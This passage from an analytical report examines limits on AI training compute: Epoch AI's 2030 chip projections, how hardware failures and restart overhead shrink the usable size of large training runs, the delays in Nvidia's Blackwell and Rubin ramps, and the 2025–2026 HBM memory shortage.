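The growth rate for dies contributes most to the range of results. The stock at the end of 2030 is more than nine times as large with growth of 100% a year as with 30%. The announced plans available to Epoch AI ran only until about 2026, and it assumed that growth could stay in the same range for four more years. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, think a possible shortage of skilled workers will probably keep total computing capacity below 1e36 FLOP by 2034, but that limit is so far above anything in Epoch AI's projection that it hardly constrains 2030. In its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expected the trends to continue but listed chip supply among the credible reasons for a slowdown.

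The 44% yearly gain per chip may include some growth that is already counted in production. Part of Blackwell's advantage over the H100, for example, comes from its second computing die. The production growth of 30% to 100% is measured in dies of a fixed size, so multiplying it by a gain that comes partly from extra dies makes the projected stock too large. Epoch AI warned in a footnote that the number of chips could grow more slowly than the number of dies, but its model still multiplies production growth by the gain in FLOP/s. The size of any overestimate depends on how much of the 44% comes from extra dies rather than better ones.

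Epoch AI also found that the wafer cap made no significant difference by 2030. That holds for the middle row, where GPUs would need 1.2 million of 4.3 million wafers in 2030. In the bottom row they would need 4.6 million, more than TSMC's entire leading-edge output, so the fastest growth is possible only if wafer production also exceeds the central estimate.

The width of the published range may be partly due to an error in how Epoch AI correlated two inputs, growth in chip production and the length of training runs. Epoch AI reasoned that developers would train for longer if chip production were a tight constraint, which implies a negative correlation, with slow growth paired with long runs. But the correlation in its table is positive, 0.5, which pairs fast growth with long runs. This widens the range of run sizes at both ends and should leave the median about the same.

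The 33% share was based on all of Google's accelerators, including those that serve cloud customers and products such as search. One frontier developer can use a much smaller share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025.

Finally, the model counts chips as usable as soon as they are made, which leaves out the quarter or two between sale and operation. Large sites can take longer. Epoch AI has since estimated that building a very large data centre takes one to three years. A run of 100 million H100e would also need far more chips to work together than any developer had tried in 2024, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000.

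## 2024–2026: Hardware failures and the usable size of one run

Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Larger runs are interrupted more often, so a developer with ten times as many chips gets less than ten times as much training out of them. The shortfall depends mainly on how quickly the run can resume.

### Why one failed chip stops everything

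For a large run, a developer makes several copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each a different share of the data. A replica of a large model is split across thousands of chips. In every step, each replica calculates how the model's numbers should change to fit its own data, and these changes are called gradients. In synchronous training, the chips add up the gradients from all replicas and apply the total, so every replica begins the next step with the same numbers.

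When a chip fails, its replica loses a piece of the model and can't finish the training step. The other replicas can't update either, because each update uses the sum of the results from all replicas. The usual communication software also fixes the list of participating chips at start-up, so engineers have to restart all of them and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The run loses any progress made since that checkpoint.

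If chips fail independently, each once every H hours on average, a cluster of N chips has a failure every H/N hours on average, so doubling the cluster halves the average time between failures.

### How often chips fail

Meta's training run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and one on a million chips about every three minutes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU faults caused 58.7% of the total, while host processors and ordinary memory caused two interruptions each. Maintenance and other planned work stopped the run another 47 times.

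Other Meta clusters have had rates on both sides of this. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records from two clusters, one with 16,000 A100s and one with 8,000. The larger had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the smaller 2.34. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one failure per 30,000 and 82,000 chip-hours. Failures became more frequent roughly in proportion to job size, up to the largest jobs of about 4,000 GPUs. (The paper also gives a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, which is hard to square with the 29 hours that its rate for the larger cluster implies.)

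The failure rate also changed over time, ranging on the larger cluster from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 servers that made up 1.2% of that cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers a day, or one per 83,000 chip-hours if each server held eight GPUs. High-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23%. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives a failure every 18 minutes, or one per 30,000 chip-hours. At the 32,000-GPU rate, there would be a failure every 50 minutes, and the paper does not explain the difference. A fair middle value is 50,000 chip-hours per failure, but the figure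 for a given cluster could easily be 1.7 times higher or lower.

### What it costs to restart every chip

Frequent saves take time away from training, and infrequent ones mean more work to redo after a failure. Let s be the time a save takes, t the interval between saves, M the mean time between failures and r the time to restart. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is roughly

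s/t + t/(2M) + r/M.

The restart term does not depend on t. The sum of the other two is smallest when −s/t² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives

best interval = √(2 × s × M).

Take a 30-second save and a 3-minute restart. At 100,000 chips M is 1,800 seconds, so the best interval is √(2 × 30 × 1,800), or about 330 seconds. Saving then takes 9% of the time, repeated work another 9% and restarts 10%, for a total of 28%. Adding the terms like this is only an approximation. If failures arrive at random and can also strike during saves and restarts, the useful share of the time is

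t / [M × e^(r/M) × (e^((t+s)/M) − 1)],

which comes to 75%. The run loses a quarter of its time.

At a million chips, M is only 180 seconds and the best interval between saves falls to 104 seconds. Saving takes 29% of the time, repeated work 29% and restarts 100%, which total more than 100%. The exact formula gives a useful share of 19%, because the run occasionally goes a few minutes without a failure. A million chips would then do the work of about 190,000, which is no more than half a million would do.

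Three minutes is also an optimistic estimate for a restart at these sizes. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to 10 minutes at 98,000 GPUs, even with spare machines ready. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also from Meta, attributes part of this growth to a start-up calculation whose running time rises with the square of the number of chips.

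Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to training. This assumes evenly spaced failures. If failures come at random, some happen during a restart, and the same averages give e^(−10/18), or 57%. Both figures leave out the work lost between the last save and each failure.

### Faster saves and spare machines

Saving to memory instead of storage removes most of the first two sources of lost time. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, copies each machine's training state into its main memory and sends a backup to another machine that is unlikely to fail at the same time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 16,384 GPUs with a save after every step. Each save held up training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for an ordinary save. Google had already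 stopped relying on periodic saves to storage for its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the share of time spent on useful training rose from 85% to 97% in the largest run.

In the example above, instant saves after every step would raise the useful share from 75% to 90% at 100,000 chips, and from 19% to only 37% at a million. Almost all the remaining loss would come from restarts.

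Spare machines shorten restarts and take up little capacity. ByteDance keeps four spares, already started and checked, for every 1,024 machines in use, which is enough in 99% of cases. Recovering with them is almost 11 times as fast as relaunching the whole job. For a cluster of a million GPUs, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that 480 spare servers, under 0.4% of the total, would be enough even if each replacement took a day.

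Google sets aside more chips as spares. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 9,216 TPUs divided into blocks of 64. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors can connect any of the blocks, so a spare block can replace a failed one anywhere in the system. Running four jobs of 2,048 chips each leaves 1,024 chips, or 11%, as spares. These can run low-priority work until a job needs them.

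### Continuing without the failed replica

The other replicas can also keep training while engineers repair the one that failed. Meta tested this on 98,304 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. When a replica fails, the others wait up to 60 seconds for it, drop it, repeat the interrupted step and continue with 11. After the repair, the returning replica copies the current state from a healthy one. For one step it contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the total unchanged, and all 12 replicas end the step with the same state.

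From one short experiment, Salpekar and colleagues project that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. In their calculation, the whole run stalls for 3 of every 18 minutes, works at 11/12 of its speed for 7 and at full speed for 8. (The printed formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) In the experiment, however, the run stopped for about 3 minutes when they shut down a replica and for another 100 seconds when it returned, which would give about 72%. The team later found fixes for two software problems that caused half of the first stall, but had not repeated the test.

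Temporarily training on fewer replicas also changes how much data the model sees in each step. Meta could test the effect on model quality only with much smaller models on 256 GPUs, and found no lasting harm.

Google recovers from hardware failures faster. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each failure interrupted training for tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the run had to wait for healthy machines. Training continued at about 97% of full speed during the repair.

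The cost of a missing replica does not grow with the cluster. With a 10-minute repair and a failure every 50,000 chip-hours, the average share of chips out of use is

8,192 × (1/6) / 50,000 = 2.7%.

A larger cluster has more failures, but each one removes a smaller fraction of the chips. If each failure also pauses every replica, the lost time grows with the number of failures. A 30-second pause after each failure wastes 1.7% of the time at 100,000 chips and 17% at a million. To use a million chips well, developers would have to remove most of this pause as well as the full restart.

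*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests a Google method in which eight groups of chips train more independently, exchange far less data, and carry on when one group fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each interrupted once a year, 88% of the time went to useful training. That is a harsh test, because a chip would fail every 26 seconds, and each chip would fail almost six times as often as Meta's did. But the failures were simulated, and the models were tiny by frontier standards. *SPARe* (2026) has replicas duplicate some of one another's work. In a model of a 600,000-H100 cluster, this improved training time by 40% to 50% over checkpoints alone.

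### Slow chips and silent errors

Some faults slow a run without stopping it. In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheating GPU can delay thousands. Meta finds such chips by recording when each one joins a shared exchange of data, since the one that regularly joins last is probably causing the delay. Slow network links can have a similar effect. In *MCCL*, Ferrero (2026) simulated link faults and found that rerouting traffic around them could cut training time by a factor of up to 2.85 for a Llama model and 4.99 for a DeepSeek model.

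Silent data corruption is harder to find because a defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. The exchange of gradients then spreads those numbers to every replica. Google expected this to affect its first Gemini run every week or two. Numerical problems interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of faulty chips, so the company also runs calculations with known answers on suspect machines. Google repeats any suspicious step and compares the results chip by chip, and its newest TPUs have a built-in hardware self-test.

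### Effective training time so far

Effective training time, which Google calls goodput, is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes useful progress.

| Run | Chips | Effective training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | 16,384 | over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
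| Google, first Gemini | several data centres | 97% | *Gemini* |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% | Jouppi and colleagues |
| Meta, failure test | about 98,000 | 80% (calculated) | Salpekar and colleagues |

Meta did better at 32,000 GPUs than it had at 16,384, so engineering can outpace the growth in failures for a time. New hardware tends to be less reliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of early-production accelerators where the longest uninterrupted large job went from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July, after engineers automated fault detection and recovery.

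### Whether failures limit the size of a run

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures do not prevent larger training runs. It sets the limit at the cluster size where a save would take as long as the time between failures. With the 2.5-second saves it estimates for Llama 3.1, the limit is 70 million GPUs. Saving to the memory of other GPUs takes 0.32 seconds and raises the limit to 560 million. If the model grows along with the cluster, the limit rises to at least 94 billion, because the amount of data to save grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs. This figure assumes that network capacity grows at least that fast.

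This test leaves out restart time, which accounts for most of the loss in Meta's data. Epoch AI estimates that reloading Llama 3.1 from storage took about five minutes. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes on average. With Meta's later figures, a 10-minute restart and one failure per 30,000 chip-hours, the time between failures equals the restart time at only 180,000 GPUs. Reading the saved state from another machine's memory helps less than Epoch AI's argument suggests, because much of Meta's restart time goes to reconnecting chips and preparing the first step.

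Restarting every chip after a failure limits the size of a run, probably to a few hundred thousand chips. Epoch AI's conclusion can still hold for runs that drop the failed part and continue, which Google and Meta have shown to work. The overhead of this method is higher than the 2.1% that Epoch AI calculated for saves and repeated work in the Llama run.

### The discount on installed chips

For a run on 100,000 chips or more, it seems reasonable to deduct 15% from the installed number, with a range of 5% to 30%. The low end matches Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and the high end is close to the figure from its 98,000-GPU test with the stalls as measured. Google's 7% loss is below the central figure, and Meta's projected 20% is above it. The deduction includes spares, which need less than 1% if they can replace any failed machine.

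The loss from hardware failures is much less certain for 2030. At today's failure rate per chip, Epoch AI's median run of roughly 11 million chips would have a failure every 16 seconds, which is less than the 20 seconds Meta needs for a single training step. Later chips may also fail more often, because each has more dies and memory stacks. A 15% loss at that size assumes that a method like the one Google simulated works in practice.

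The discount for failures multiplies the number of chips in the run formula by 0.85, unless the utilisation figure already counts time lost to failures. With this discount, the earlier example of 100,000 H100e running for 100 days yields 5.9e26 FLOP instead of 6.9e26, and the 2024 estimate of the chip ceiling for 2030 falls from 9e29 to about 7.7e29 FLOP.

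## 2024–2026: Late starts and low yields from Blackwell to Rubin

Many chips fail before they reach a data centre, and new designs usually fail most often. Between 2024 and 2026, Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell and then to Rubin. Each new generation had more computing power per chip, but this raised world output only once TSMC could make the chip in volume with few rejects.

### How defects ruin dies

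A speck of dust or a flaw in the printed pattern can break a circuit, and one bad spot may make a whole die useless. Let D be the average number of such defects per square centimetre and A the area of the die, so that the average die has A × D defects. Now divide the die into n tiny patches, each with a chance of AD/n of containing a defect. The chance that every patch is clean is (1 − AD/n)^n, and as the patches get smaller this approaches

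yield = e^(−A × D).

The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimetres. Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.81 defects and the yield is 44%. A wafer fits about 63 whole dies, so about 28 would work. This matches the number of good H100 dies per wafer in Epoch AI's calculations. At twice the defect density, the yield falls to 20% and about 12 dies work.

The formula is somewhat pessimistic. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. Nvidia also sells the H100 with some of its computing units switched off, so it can still use many dies that have a defective unit.

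A die half as large would have a 67% yield at the same defect density. Two small dies therefore waste less silicon than one large die, provided the manufacturer tests them before joining them. If it joined them untested, both would have to work, and the yield of working pairs would be about 44%, the same as for the large die.

### How yields multiply in a package

Tests on separate parts miss some faults, and assembly can damage parts that worked. A Blackwell package contains two large computing dies and eight memory stacks, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes. Suppose each of these ten parts has a 99% chance of working after assembly, and the joining itself succeeds 95% of the time. The yield of the package is then

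0.99¹⁰ × 0.95 = 86%.

An H100, with one die and five working stacks, would reach 89% on the same assumptions. If the chance for each part drops from 99% to 98%, the Blackwell package's yield falls by eight percentage points, to 78%.

Memory stacks have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of bonding properly, only 89% of the stacks work.

Through 2025 Nvidia could replace bad dies by ordering more wafers, but it had no spare CoWoS capacity or HBM to replace failed packages.

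### Blackwell starts a quarter late

Nvidia presented Blackwell in March 2024. In May, Huang expected production shipments to begin in the quarter ending in July and to increase the next quarter. Engineers then found a design flaw. The chip worked, but too few of the chips produced were usable. In August, Nvidia announced that it had changed the GPU's mask to improve the yield and that volume production would start in the quarter ending in January 2025. Press reports put the delay at three months or more. Huang later said that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault.

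A mask is the plate whose pattern a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. Changing it doesn't fix finished dies, so TSMC has to print new ones and then needs about eight more weeks to package and test them. Even a quick correction can therefore delay deliveries by a quarter.

The trade press most often linked the flaw to CoWoS-L, which Nvidia was using for a large product for the first time. The dies, silicon bridges, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package and strain the tiny joints between the dies and the bridges.

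Nvidia took in $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the January quarter, more than the several billion it had expected. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that is roughly 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs. Volume rose quickly after that quarter.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Blackwell's progress |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $36 billion | $11 billion of Blackwell revenue |
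| April 2025 | about $39 billion | nearly 70% of computing revenue |
| July 2025 | about $41 billion | B300, a refreshed version, reaches perhaps half of Blackwell sales |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | B300 reaches two thirds of Blackwell sales |

Sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, rose in the July quarter, after the company had described the transition to Blackwell as nearly complete. Nvidia (2025) reported that data-centre revenue in the October quarter was 66% higher than a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 came to account for most of the computing power Nvidia sold.

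### Trouble with 72-GPU racks

Customers bought most Blackwell GPUs in the NVL72, a rack that connects 72 of them so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The rack needs liquid cooling, which few earlier Nvidia systems used. In a personal blog post, *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson relays widespread reports that overheating and coolant leaks delayed the racks. The post is weak evidence by itself, but the *Financial Times* also reported in May 2025 that Nvidia's suppliers had fixed leaks, overheating and faulty connections and were shipping more racks.

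Like a package, a rack is more likely to have a fault the more parts it contains. If each of 72 GPUs and its connections has a 99% chance of working at first start, all 72 work in only 48% of racks. Technicians can replace a bad part, so these faults delay the rack rather than waste chips.

The delay is also hard to see in sales figures, because Nvidia often sells its GPUs to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts from Nvidia's revenue, counts a GPU as sold even if a leaking rack then keeps it out of use for two months. Rack problems therefore widen the gap between stock and operating stock, and a revenue chart can make the ramp in usable chips look faster than it was.

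### Rubin arrives in August 2026

Huang introduced Rubin in January 2026 as a set of six chips that work together, and Nvidia planned to have systems on sale in the second half of the year. Rubin uses HBM4, a new generation of memory. Before Nvidia can use a supplier's HBM4 stacks in volume, it has to qualify them, which means checking that they run reliably at full speed beside its own dies. Late approval can delay an accelerator even when its dies and packaging are ready.

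By June some doubted Vera Rubin's schedule, but server suppliers rejected those doubts and expected an upswing from the third quarter, Lee (2026) reported in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*. The suppliers turned out to be right, though they had an interest in saying so. Component production had begun in the spring, and Nvidia shipped the first racks for revenue in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, dates the first shipments to early August.

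That was just too late for the quarter that ended on 26 July, in which Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales. When Nvidia (2026) published the results a month later, it described Rubin as "ramping into full production" and named five cloud companies where racks were running. Nvidia had yet to report any Rubin revenue, so "full production" in such announcements evidently means that the factories have started.

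In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, forecast that Rubin would make up about 20% of data-centre revenue in the next quarter. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, a little under 19% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported in November for the quarter to 25 October. Rubin's revenue in dollars matched the forecast, and its share was lower only because total sales were higher than expected.

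Kress called Rubin's ramp the fastest in Nvidia's history. That is true in dollars, but Nvidia was about three times as large as in Blackwell's first quarter of volume sales, when Blackwell made up almost a third of data-centre revenue. Rubin's start looks smooth rather than unusually fast.

Installation seems to have become faster. Nvidia says the largest cloud companies put Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks took (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). These customers had buildings and cooling ready, so a month is probably close to the minimum.

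Nvidia's profit margin provides only limited evidence about Rubin's yield. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 75% to 74.8% in the October quarter. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia linked the decline to the early stages of the rollout and expected 71% to 72% in the next quarter. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, a fall of about three percentage points would mean about $4 billion in extra costs. Low early yields would raise costs, but so would expensive memory, and Nvidia was also absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already accepted at fixed prices.

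The transition caused no obvious drop in revenue. On the November 2025 earnings call, Kress expected half a trillion dollars of Blackwell and Rubin revenue between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026 (Rev, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). Nvidia's data-centre revenue from February 2025 to October 2026 was about $465 billion, if the quarter ending in January 2026 contributed about $60 billion. At the pace Nvidia forecast for the following quarter, the total would reach about $550 billion by the end of December. Some of that is Hopper revenue, but probably less than $50 billion, so Kress's figure seems to have been right even though Rubin contributed for only five months.

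### Longer tests slow the lines

According to press reports that Tom's Hardware cites, a finished Blackwell package takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper one, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC seems to have confirmed these figures.

If they are right, a tester that handles 1,000 Hopper packages a day handles 250 to 330 Blackwells, or about 140 Rubins. A Blackwell GPU in an NVL72 rack counts as about 2.5 H100e, so each tester would handle roughly 620 to 830 H100e a day instead of 1,000. The number of testers would therefore have to grow faster than the computing power produced.

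The same press reports say that waiting times for packaging and test equipment, previously three to six months, have stretched to as long as eight. A manufacturer that discovers a shortage of machines in January might not fix it until September. Test times probably matter most early in a ramp, when engineers are still looking for faults and have not yet decided which checks they can shorten.

### What a two-quarter delay costs

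Suppose packaging lines can make 100 accelerators a quarter, and each old chip provides one unit of computing power and each new chip two. The new chip takes a third of the lines in its first quarter of production, two thirds in its second and all of them after that, roughly as Blackwell did.

| Case | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip on time | 133 | 167 | 200 | 200 | 700 |
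| Two quarters late, old chip keeps selling | 100 | 100 | 133 | 167 | 500 |
| Two quarters late, old chip withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 67 | 133 | 200 |

The two-quarter delay cuts the year's computing power by 29% if the old chip stays on sale and by 71% if it does not. A one-quarter delay like Blackwell's cuts it by 14% if the old chip stays on sale. If the packaging lines grow 60% a year, the two-quarter loss with the old chip on sale is 28% instead of 29%.

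Nvidia's results suggest that the middle row is the realistic case. Data-centre revenue excluding Rubin was about $88 billion in the October 2026 quarter, compared with $89 billion in the quarter before, so Rubin sales added to Blackwell sales instead of replacing them. Hopper still brought in $2.4 billion from China, four years after its launch.

The example assumes that both chips use the same amount of packaging. If the new chip uses one and a half times as much, switching all the lines to it raises computing power by only a third, and a two-quarter delay reduces computing power by 13%. If it uses twice as much, the delay doesn't reduce computing power while packaging is the limit.

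Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's new computing power, so a 29% loss at Nvidia would reduce the amount added that year by about 19%. When the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's sales make up 60% of the stock at year's end. The stock would therefore be about 11% smaller, which growth would make up in seven weeks.

A single delay in 2026 would hardly affect a training run in 2030, because the missing chips would be about 0.3% of the stock at the end of 2030 if the stock kept growing at the same rate. A delay in 2030 would reduce the stock by the full 11%. Repeated delays would also be more serious. If every later generation came half a year late, and chips improved by the 44% a year that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the chips on sale at any date would be 17% less powerful than planned.

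### Slower growth or a lull between generations

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed further after 2024, from its average of 2.5-fold a year. The slowdown is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations, because its data ended before Nvidia had recorded any Rubin sales.

Prices partly support this explanation. At the middle of Epoch AI's price range, Blackwell cost about $15,000 per H100e in 2025, while an H100 cost about $26,000. Each dollar moved from Hopper to Blackwell therefore bought 1.7 times as much computing power. Computing power could grow much faster than Nvidia's revenue during the switch, but afterward the two had to grow at about the same rate.

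The later move from the B200 to the B300 may even have given customers fewer H100e per dollar, although the B300 is a better chip. Epoch AI estimates that it costs 10% to 20% more, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory, and its 8-bit speed is about the same. Some slowdown in H100e growth was therefore to be expected even with strong demand, which showed in Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the July 2026 quarter, 2.2 times its level a year earlier.

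A new generation of chips can quickly change total computing power. Epoch AI attributes part of the jump in Google's TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 to a shift to more powerful chips.

A lull plausibly explains at least part of the slowdown, but the October quarter is not enough to confirm this or rule it out, because Rubin was still less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If the explanation is right, growth in H100e should pick up clearly in the first half of 2027. Kress expected sales to the largest cloud companies to accelerate as Rubin supply grew, but she also expected supply to remain a bottleneck. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion between July and October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. A memory shortage could keep growth slow even with Rubin in full production.

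## 2025–2026: Memory becomes the limit

The memory shortage behind Nvidia's contracts began in 2025, while TSMC was catching up on packaging. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. The three companies that make nearly all HBM also make most of the world's ordinary computer memory, and they can use the same wafers for either. A wafer yields only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary memory, so the supply for accelerators depends partly on what buyers of phones, PCs and servers will pay for the memory in them.

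### How makers build an HBM stack

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge. HBM stores data the same way, but each stack has over a thousand data lines, compared with about a hundred between a PC's memory and its processor.

To make HBM, a manufacturer starts with DRAM wafers and builds thousands of narrow copper columns into each die. It grinds the wafers down until the columns reach both faces, cuts out the dies, and stacks eight or twelve of them with their columns aligned. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the accelerator. In HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, a twelve-layer stack holds 36 gigabytes, three in each die. Nvidia's B300 has eight such stacks, with 96 memory dies and 288 gigabytes in total.

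According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), wafer area that could yield three gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, yields one gigabyte of HBM. Part of the loss comes from the columns and the circuits for the data lines, which take up area that an ordinary die uses for storage. The rest comes from the lower yield of stacked dies.

Some assumed numbers show how the two combine. Suppose an HBM die holds half as many bits per square millimetre as an ordinary one. Suppose also that 80% of HBM dies work and 89% of stacks survive assembly, so that 71% of the dies end up in a good stack, compared with 90% of ordinary dies that a maker can sell. The ratio is then

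2 × 0.90 / 0.71 = 2.5.

If the maker cuts one base die from the same kind of wafer for every twelve memory dies, it rises to about 2.7.

HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, and they take up more of each die. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). In June 2026 Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said only that it was above three and rising with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). Samsung expects it to rise again with the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5. Their dies are larger and need many more layers of metal wiring, according to 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026). Each extra layer occupies factory machines for longer.

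### Four designers take nearly all the supply

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about two thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the size of the market from Micron, which put it at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The four companies' share for all of 2025 was about 90%, so their spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Nvidia's spending alone rose from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

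HBM also grew as a share of what the four spent on chip components, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if all the component price estimates were wrong in the least favourable direction, the first figure could be from 42% to 62% and the second from 54% to 73%. The increase is probably more certain than either level, because an error in a price estimate would tend to move both figures in the same direction. Logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%, and packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

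These figures measure spending rather than gigabytes, so part of the growth comes from designers' move to newer and more expensive memory. Some of the memory also went into inventory rather than straight into accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the accelerator materials Nvidia held in January 2026, or roughly $1.4 billion. Nvidia was using more than $8 billion of HBM a quarter, so this was about two weeks' supply.

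### Export controls and larger memories

Epoch AI gives two reasons for the change. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, which had been a major buyer. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, worth about $1.4 billion, or nearly a fifth of the world market for the whole quarter. The buyers were probably stocking up before the rules took effect.

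Export controls help explain why the four designers' share rose, but not why memory ran short, since the controls alone left more HBM for American companies. All other buyers' combined HBM purchases fell from about $6 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, which freed $2.5 billion for the four designers. The remaining $17 billion or so of the designers' extra HBM came from market growth. But the controls had a larger effect than the $2.5 billion drop, because the other buyers would have taken about $12 billion in 2025 if they had kept their share.

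The shortage itself came from demand, and especially from chips with more memory. Memory per chip rose from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 192 in the B200 and 288 in the B300. Much of this increase went along with more computing power, but not all of it. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the B200 needs 77 gigabytes for each H100e and the B300 needs 115. If HBM is the limit, switching production from the B200 to the B300 reduces the number of H100e by a third. (Customers still wanted the B300, because the extra memory helps it run large models.)

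Export controls on finished chips also tied up some memory. At the end of 2025 Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s, many of which it hoped to sell in China. Their HBM would have been enough for about 340,000 B300s.

### The choice between HBM and ordinary DRAM

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control about 95% of DRAM production (Fortune, 2026). The bank Nomura estimates that SK Hynix has almost half of the HBM market (cited in Mediafax, *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*, 2026). Each company decides how many of its wafers to use for HBM, presumably based on profit.

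Let p be the price of a gigabyte of HBM and q the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Let k be the trade ratio, and a the extra cost of stacking and testing a gigabyte of HBM. A wafer earns more as HBM if

p > k × q + a.

With invented prices of $12 for HBM and $3 for ordinary DRAM, and with k = 3 and a = $1, HBM has to sell for more than $10, which it does. If ordinary DRAM doubles to $6, HBM has to sell for more than $19, or more than $25 if k = 4. Each $1 rise in the price of ordinary DRAM therefore raises the minimum price for HBM by $3 or $4, depending on k.

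Ordinary memory became much more expensive. Micron's average DRAM price rose about 20% in the quarter that ended in November 2025, a rate that would double the price in a year, while its shipments grew only slightly. Prices were still climbing a year later. SK Hynix's rose by a high-twenties percentage between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026).

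Makers negotiate HBM prices well in advance, so these did not keep up with the price of ordinary memory. By December 2025 Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Buyers of ordinary memory had no such protection, so the makers' profits rose.

| Profit margin | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, operating margin, July–September | 47% | 80% |
| Micron, gross margin, June–August | about 46% | 87% |
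| Micron, gross margin on memory for cars and embedded devices, March–May | 26% | 79% |

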